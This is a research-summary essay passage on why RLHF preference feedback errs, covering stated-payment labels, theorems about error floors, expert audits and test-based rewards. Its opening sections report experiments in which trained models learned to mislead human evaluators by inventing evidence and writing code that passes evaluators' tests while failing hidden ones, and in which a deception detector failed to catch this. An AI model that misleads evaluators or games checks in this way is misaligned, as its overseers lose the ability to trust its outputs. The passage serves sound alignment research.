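In the shared-error example, the share of misjudged pairs was fixed at a tenth. Optimisation can raise it, because a policy is rewarded for whatever people approve of, including convincing mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this happens in ordinary training, without any instruction to deceive.

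In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it once against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and once against a general reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers. The other task was programming, where they had found that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. They therefore based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

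They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
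|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they show that errors on the same questions became harder to spot.

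On the reading task, training raised the rate at which readers approved wrong answers from below one half to above it. A majority vote of a large panel would therefore have rejected a typical wrong answer before training but approved one afterwards, and adding readers would then have made approval more likely. These rates are averages over questions that varied in difficulty, but they suggest that optimisation can lead majority voting to approve errors it would otherwise have caught.

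The trained model invented authoritative-looking evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full suite.

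The fault lay in the reward, not in careless evaluation. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). Even so, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after training. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. An existing technique for detecting deliberately deceptive models from their internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model built to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the models that misled evaluators.

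The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators judged one answer at a time, whereas preference labels compare two. Seeing a second answer might expose some mistakes. However, a similar divergence appeared in a much larger model when users in trials preferred the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

### What choices leave out

A preference label doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 units on each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more valuable.

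No training method that uses only choices between answers to the same prompt can always find the most preferred model. Suppose one model gives the better answer on one prompt and a second model gives the better answer on another. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their labels are identical, so any method must choose the same model for both developers, and that choice is wrong for one of them.

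The theorem matters only if training has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, and the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began, so such trade-offs do occur.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. It therefore treats removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice as equally large improvements, because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases. Most datasets also have just one label per pair, so they don't show how often people would choose each answer in any particular pair.

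Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements, and annotators reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The reward model then learns to match the stated amount w:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

In one experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on the payments selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version trained on payments selected the preferred model 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%.

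The results from full training were more modest. On held-out data, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without). When cases were weighted by their stated value, the payment method led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on questions of style, as expected of a method that concentrates on larger problems.

The annotators never actually paid the amounts they stated, and people often overstate what they would pay in such surveys. Dividing each person's amounts by their typical spread puts everyone on a similar scale, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. Stated payments also can't correct an error that annotators share, since someone who believes dangerous medical advice will offer money to keep it. When an annotator has no settled preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue is often true of questions about values,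 an exact amount makes the label look more informative than it is.

### Theorems about error floors

Some researchers have tried to prove that human feedback always leaves some error. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, states a theorem with three main assumptions:

1. Everything the model learns about the true target during training comes through human supervision.
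2. Training finds the model that fits the human signals best.
3. Any model that fits the human signals best is worse on the true target than the best available model, by at least a fixed amount.

Under these assumptions, the trained model's error stays at least that amount above the minimum, however much data and computing power the developer uses. This follows almost immediately, because the third assumption already contains the gap. The theorem is still useful for organising the question, since a team can then ask whether the third assumption is true of its own labels.

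Random label flips generally don't prevent a reward model from becoming more accurate than its labels, because they usually leave the ranking of answers intact. A single label from an annotator who is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information about which answer is better, but 30,000 such labels can carry about 5,700 bits, and new labels keep adding to the total. Shared errors do limit the model's accuracy. If annotators share an error that favours the worse answer on a tenth of pairs, the model that best fits their labels also prefers the worse answer on those pairs.

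According to another theorem in the same work, any human bias that varies between policies must lead to a worse choice of policy. This is too strong, because the best policy remains the best if people merely exaggerate real differences in quality, as a majority vote does. The experiment on real preference data also provides little support. Reward models trained on 1,000 pairs scored between 40% and 44% with human labels alone and between 44% and 47% with an added signal from a small language model, all below the 50% that guessing would give.

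*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats feedback as two steps, in which people turn their values into judgements and then their judgements into visible signals. If too much information is lost in these steps, some risk remains however large the dataset is. This is consistent with the argument about strength of preference, since a million more choices between answers to the same prompt would still not show how one developer weighs a medical error against a clumsy sentence.

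These results are compatible with the experiments in which students outperformed their supervisors. A pretrained model has learned from textbooks, working code and expert writing as well as from the annotators' labels. Rodriguez Dominguez counts curated human text as supervision too, so the first assumption would still hold. But the floor would then depend on what people collectively know and have written down, and could be well below the error rate of 50 contractors. The theorem also allows for outside signals, such as running a program or looking up a fact. These lower the floor if they add information about the target, and remove it if they settle the question completely.

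### Experts, time and AI critiques

The limit rises when annotators get better at judging the pairs that most people get wrong. Suppose the team in the shared-error example trains its annotators until they are right 90% of the time on the ordinary pairs, but still 30% on the misjudged ones. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, but even with unlimited votes, the majority is still right on only 90% of pairs. If the team instead raises accuracy on the misjudged pairs from 30% to 60%, average accuracy rises only to 78%, but with enough votes the majority is right on every pair.

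Experts are worth paying for where they know something that other annotators don't. A doctor, for example, may recognise dangerous advice that sounds reasonable. There is less reason to expect experts to judge tone or length better than other annotators, and travel experts who compared itineraries agreed with one another no more often than contractors who compared summaries.

A small expert audit can show how large the problem is. The team could have experts label 200 random pairs and compare their choices with the reward model's, because the model has already averaged out many of the random errors in the labels. If the experts are reliable and find the model wrong on 20 pairs, its error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 points. The team should then look for a common cause, because some of those mistakes will come from the model rather than the labels. At the earlier figure of $10 to $30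 per expert comparison, the audit would cost $2,000 to $6,000.

More time can also help. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers. The readers who approved so many wrong answers had three minutes each. Their mistakes therefore reflect the limits of hurried judgement, and people working together without a deadline could do better.

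Removing time limits does not fully solve the problem, though. The people whose judgements were used to train the task-specific reward model also had no time limit, and training against that model still raised approval of wrong answers by 24 points. One possible reason is that a reward model has to generalise from human judgements, and a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes even if the original labels were careful.

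AI critiques could save some of that time by pointing annotators to a suspicious line of code or a quotation that isn't in the passage. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debate between models and AI-written tests as promising aids, but note that researchers have seldom tried them on subtle, misleading errors. Researchers on Anthropic's automated research project tuned four published methods by hand, including one that trained the strong model to write critiques for the weak supervisor. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap. That is discouraging, but the supervisor was a model with half a billion parameters, and a person may make better use of a critique.

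A critic can also make the same mistakes as the policy. Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that AI evaluators favour answers from related models even when people judge the answers equally good. If the critic misses the policy's errors, its approval will make annotators more confident in a wrong answer.

A team could test a critic before relying on it by collecting answers that people have approved but are known to be wrong, then measuring how many new annotators approve them when they can see the critique. The test should include an equal number of correct answers, because a critic that finds fault with everything would also lower approval of the wrong ones.

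### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, the team can avoid human judgement by running a program or comparing a result with a known answer. Such checks make mistakes too. Suppose a check accepts correct answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. If a policy answers correctly a share c of the time, its average reward is

βc + α(1 − c) = α + (β − α)c

The reward rises with correctness whenever the check accepts correct answers at a higher rate (β) than wrong ones (α), so its errors slow learning but don't change its direction. Aksu measures the value of a check by the factor β/α, which is how much a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. For example, a test suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 19.

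Human approval can be measured in the same way. In the programming experiment, evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. If they approved 80% of correct programs both times, their approval multiplied the odds that a program was correct by 2.7 before training, but by only 1.7 afterwards.

This calculation treats every wrong answer as equally likely to pass. In practice, some wrong answers pass every time, and optimisation will find them. In the programming experiment, the reward was an automatic check using two easy tests. Some programs passed these tests but failed on harder inputs, and the model learned to write such programs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies learning from unreliable checks, similarly distinguishes random noise from the systematic biases that AI-generated supervision can introduce. A team should therefore keep some tests out of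 training and see whether the policy's success on those rises as fast as its reward.

Tests also cover only part of what people want, so it makes sense to use them for correctness and to use preference labels for clarity, tone and usefulness. Annotators would then compare only answers that had passed the tests, so they would be less likely to prefer one that is persuasive but wrong.

Laboratories still collect human preferences, as Anthropic confirms in its system card for Claude Opus 5. In their production trial, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used comparisons of how helpful chat answers were, which no test suite measures.
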